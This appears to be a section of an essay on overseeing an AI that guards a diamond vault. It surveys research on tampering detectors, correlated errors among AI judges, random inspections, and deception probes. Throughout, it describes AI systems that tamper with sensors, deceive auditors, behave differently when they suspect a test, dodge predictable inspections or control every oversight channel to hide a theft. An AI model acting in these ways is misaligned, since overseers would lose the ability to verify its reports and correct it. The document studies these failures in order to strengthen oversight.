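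The other datasets were harder. One contained stories about an AI that has a profit target and sometimes deceives the company's auditor instead of earning the money. On these stories, the probes beat simple methods but did much worse than a probe trained on the true answers. Another dataset contained programs that pass their tests but may still be wrong, and on it no method beat the simplest ones. Roger and colleagues note that this dataset lacks cases in which failed tampering leaves strong evidence, so the method had less to learn from.

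The method also failed on a version of the stories that stated outright whether the auditor would find evidence of tampering. The probe may have learned to report whether the overseer would find evidence instead of whether there was any tampering, much as a human simulator would. Retraining the whole model instead of a probe raised the score to between 0.90 and 0.95 in some variants. But the researchers created all the tampering, and no AI was trying to get past the detector. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how well the detector would work against a vault AI that has learned which kinds of tampering go unnoticed.

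Later work on a related problem also had mixed results. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, trained models to answer correctly when the prompt contained certain names and to follow a faulty rule when it contained others. Detectors learned from easy questions that the models answered properly, then had to recognise when the models used the faulty rule on hard ones. The same research group, EleutherAI, had reported an average AUROC of 0.95 in an earlier version, but that version used only one name for each behaviour, so a detector could succeed by noticing the name. With 16 names for each behaviour and new names in the test, the best detector averaged 0.94 on one model but only 0.79 on another.

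Johnston and colleagues conclude that no detector worked across all models and tasks. Their models followed a bad rule instead of tampering with anything, so the comparison with the vault is indirect. Still, the result shows that the main risk of relying on trusted cases is that a detector can learn something that separates the easy cases but means little on the hard ones. Easy-to-hard generalisation carries the same risk.

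### Channels that do not share errors

Ten witnesses provide much stronger evidence than one only if they don't make the same errors. This also applies to sensors and to the AI models that developers now use to check other models' work.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of four-option questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, when random choice would give 33%. The more accurate the two models were, the more their mistakes coincided, even if they came from different companies. When one model graded the others, it overrated those weaker than itself because it marked the mistakes it shared with them as correct.

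Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that AI judges also favour models that make mistakes like their own. In one example, a large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a Llama model 67%. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. The preference remained after the researchers allowed for differences in accuracy.

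More recent models have the same problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. The number of independent votes that a panel of $k$ judges is worth is roughly

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar{\rho}},$$

where $\bar{\rho}$ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, this comes to 2.2. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time, although nine independent judges of that quality would almost never be unanimously wrong.

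Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as the right answer and deliberately included sentences on which people disagree, so some of these shared "errors" may be reasonable readings. That explanation is less plausible for forecasts, because events prove them right or wrong. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that forecasting errors by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini have an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

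Choosing a checker from a different company is an obvious remedy, but it helps less than one might hope. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, study how often two models both accept the same false claim. If they accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors have correlation $\rho$, this happens at a rate of

$$p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

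Suppose two AI checkers examine every vault for tampering. With one kind of probe, Gorbett and colleagues measured an average correlation of 0.36 within a model family and 0.26 between families. These figures give the following results:

| Tampering that each checker misses | Correlation of errors | Tampering that both miss |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 1.0% |
| 10% | 0.36 | 4.2% |
| 10% | 0.26 | 3.3% |
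| 5% | 0.36 | 2.0% |

Halving each checker's miss rate helps more here than pairing checkers from different families. The measurements are consistent with this. Pairs from different families jointly accepted 8.9% of false claims, compared with 9.8% for pairs from the same family. With another kind of probe, different-family pairs did slightly worse, accepting 8.9% compared with 8.4% for same-family pairs.

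Consistency checks find some shared errors. If two models both accept "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two", they must share an error, and overseers can tell without knowing which number is larger. But if both models accept "larger" and reject "smaller", they are wrong even though each is consistent and they agree with each other. Gorbett and colleagues prove that without labels or further assumptions, nobody can tell how often this happens.

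In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove a similar result for judges who give scores. If three judges all give a plan 9 out of 10, it may deserve a 9, or it may deserve a 4 and all three may be overrating it by 5. Neither the average nor the amount of disagreement can distinguish these cases, because the scores are the same in both. Overseers need a measure of quality from outside the panel. If they have only one, they can't distinguish its random errors from an error that all the judges share. Two outside measures with unrelated errors solve this problem, and Afrin and Shihab recommend that they work in different ways, such as an exact test and a judge from outside the panel.

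Shared errors matter more when a search can exploit them. Afrin and Shihab show that if a search picks the best-scoring of $K$ plans, the winner's score exceeds its true quality by at most $\sqrt{2v\ln K}$ on average, where $v$ measures the spread of the panel's average error. This limit assumes that large errors are no more common than on a bell curve and that the judges have no constant bias. If $v$ is 1, the limit is about 3.0 points for 100 plans and 4.3 for 10,000. Adding judges reduces the part of $v$ that comes from their separate errors but not the part that comes from shared ones. A panel that is accurate about ordinary vaults could therefore do badly on plans that the SmartVault's search has selected for their high scores.

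A fresh copy of the same model can still catch reasoning that went wrong in a particular context, as it did when Mythos 5 had explained away evidence. But the copy shares any errors the original learned in training. AI judges also can't replace most of the checking that people do. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that if a judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no method of correcting the judge's bias can cut the number of true answers needed by more than half.

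### Random inspections and experiments

The owners can also send someone in to look at vaults chosen at random. If a fraction $r$ of the vaults have been tampered with, and an inspector always recognises tampering, then $n$ inspections find at least one case with probability $1 - (1-r)^n$. For $r = 0.01$ this is 0.63 with 100 inspections and 0.95 with 300. Several things can lower it:

| Situation | 100 inspections | 300 inspections |
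|---|---|---|
| 1% tampered with | 0.63 | 0.95 |
| 1% tampered with, inspector misses half of it | 0.39 | 0.78 |
| Model foresees 80% of inspections and leaves those vaults alone | 0.18 | 0.45 |
| Model foresees every inspection | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01% tampered with | 0.01 | 0.03 |

The third row covers the case where the model still tampers with 1% of the vaults where it expects no inspection. Random inspections are a poor defence against a rare disaster, as the last row shows. It takes about 30,000 inspections to have a 95% chance of finding tampering that affects one vault in 10,000.

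Random inspections have an advantage over trusted measurements on easy cases, because a random sample includes hard cases too. They can also change what the AI has reason to do. The planner scored 0.95 for engaging the lock and 0.999 for putting up the screen. Suppose its owners inspect on a random fraction $q$ of nights, and on those nights base the reward on whether the diamond is really there. The screen's expected reward falls to $0.999(1-q) + 0.60q$, so the lock is better once $q$ exceeds about 12%. If the owners also gave a reward of −10 whenever an inspection found a screen, inspecting one night in 200 would be enough.

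All of this depends on the AI not knowing which nights the owners will choose. If it knows, it can use the lock on those nights and the screen on the others. The owners should therefore draw the nights at random after the AI has committed to its plan, and keep the schedule off any computer it can read. Rewarding the AI based on inspection results also gives it a reason to fool the inspector, perhaps with a fake that she can't tell from a diamond.

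Overseers can find more errors in the same amount of time by using a detector to choose some of the cases they inspect. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector to rank claims that two models had both accepted by how likely they were to be false. Of the claims it ranked in the top 10%, 31% to 48% were false, compared with 5% to 18% of a random sample. On unfamiliar datasets, however, the detector's AUROC fell from about 0.82 to between 0.64 and 0.66. It makes sense to still inspect some cases at random, since a detector may give its lowest ranking to a new kind of error.

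Experiments go further than inspections because the overseers change something themselves. The owners could replace the diamond with a glass copy, then ask the AI whether the diamond is safe. They would know the right answer without having to understand the model. If the AI answered wrongly, they would learn that they can't rely on that answer, though not whether the model was fooled or its report was false. They can also order actions that the AI would never choose. For example, twenty nights with the lights off would correct an AI that had always kept them on because it wrongly expected a burglar to come in the dark.

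However, the owners can only stage tampering they can think of, and the AI may behave differently if it recognises a test. Late versions of o3 changed their behaviour depending on what they believed a grader would reward. If such a model suspects that the owners made the swap, it has good reason to report the swap, so its honest answer is weak evidence of what it would report after a real theft.

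### Readings of the model's internals

Overseers can also train probes on a model's internal activity in cases with known answers, then use them where the answers are unknown. Probes are best suited to detecting when a model misreports its own picture of the world, since even a perfect probe can't correct a picture that is wrong.

A detector can have a high average score across cutoffs and still miss many cases when false alarms must be rare. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested probes on records of AI agents that sometimes falsified things while using software tools. The best probe had an AUROC of 0.979. With a cutoff that raised false alarms on 2% of harmless turns, it caught 56.8% of the runs that contained falsification. With a 1% false-alarm rate, it caught only 18.9%. If turns were independent, a run of 20 harmless turns would still set off at least one false alarm 33% of the time at the looser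 cutoff and 18% of the time at the stricter one.

The agents in this test were Gemini models, but the probe read the internal activity of a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed transcripts of the agents' actions. The results therefore show that falsification in a transcript can be detected from GLM's activity, but not that the probe detected what Gemini knew. The probe is a useful monitor, but it can't recover information that only the agent has.

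Probes also tend to be specific to the kind of deception they were trained on. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, found that a single general-purpose probe improved the AUROC by only 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception improved it by 0.108. To get the larger gain, overseers have to know in advance how the model will deceive them, so they won't have a matching probe for a tampering strategy that nobody has thought of.

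It isn't clear from present tests how much a model's internal activity reveals beyond its text. In a study of Chinese models that hide politically sensitive facts, Casademunt and colleagues found that having a language model classify the answers detected lies almost as well as their estimated upper limit. Probes gave comparable results with less computation. Probes also don't remove the problem of shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues found that using probes instead of the models' own answers reduced the share of false claims that both models accepted from 13.3% to 9.1%. Almost all of the improvement came from greater accuracy, since the probes' errors were at least as correlated as those of the answers.

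### Are the overseers any better off?

One objection is that the overseers are in the same position as the model. The guard relies on his eyes, the inspector on her gem tester, and both on what they believe about diamonds. Like the model, they can't compare their beliefs with the vault directly, and their instruments can fail unnoticed. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) describes such failures in public rankings of AI agents. In one case a grading program had not run, and in another the records contained an action that the agent never took. The results looked normal until outsiders examined the archives.

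The objection is right that overseers have no special access to the truth. When a model disagrees with them, the model may be right, so they should treat the disagreement as a reason to look again. But weak foundationalists require only that evidence have some credibility of its own, not certainty. Suppose a gem tester is right 80% of the time, whether the stone is real or fake. If four such testers with independent errors all indicate a fake, an inspector who initially saw a 1% chance that the stone was fake should raise that to 72%. She can rely on these imperfect testers without first proving that she isn't dreaming, as long as each reading depends on the stone.

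This reply explains why fallible evidence is useful, but it doesn't protect the overseers if one system influences every channel. If the vault's AI can set the testers' displays, they can all show "real" whatever is on the pedestal, so their agreement is no evidence that the stone is real. The testers' accuracy before the AI gained access doesn't help, because their displays still depended on the stone then. The AI could also influence every channel without deliberate tampering. If it writes the scale's software, summarises the guard's reports and advises the owners on which alarms to ignore, one mistake it makes could reach them by several routes.

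Even a small chance of such control limits how much extra channels can help. Suppose that after a theft each channel has a 10% chance of wrongly showing the diamond as present, and that the channels fail independently. Two channels would together miss 1% of thefts, and four would miss 0.01%. If there is also a 1% chance that the AI controls every channel and hides the theft, two channels miss about 2%, four miss 1.01%, and a hundred still miss 1%. Suppose the owners then add a guard to the four channels. If the AI can't influence him and he independently misses 10% of thefts, the figure falls to about 0.1%.
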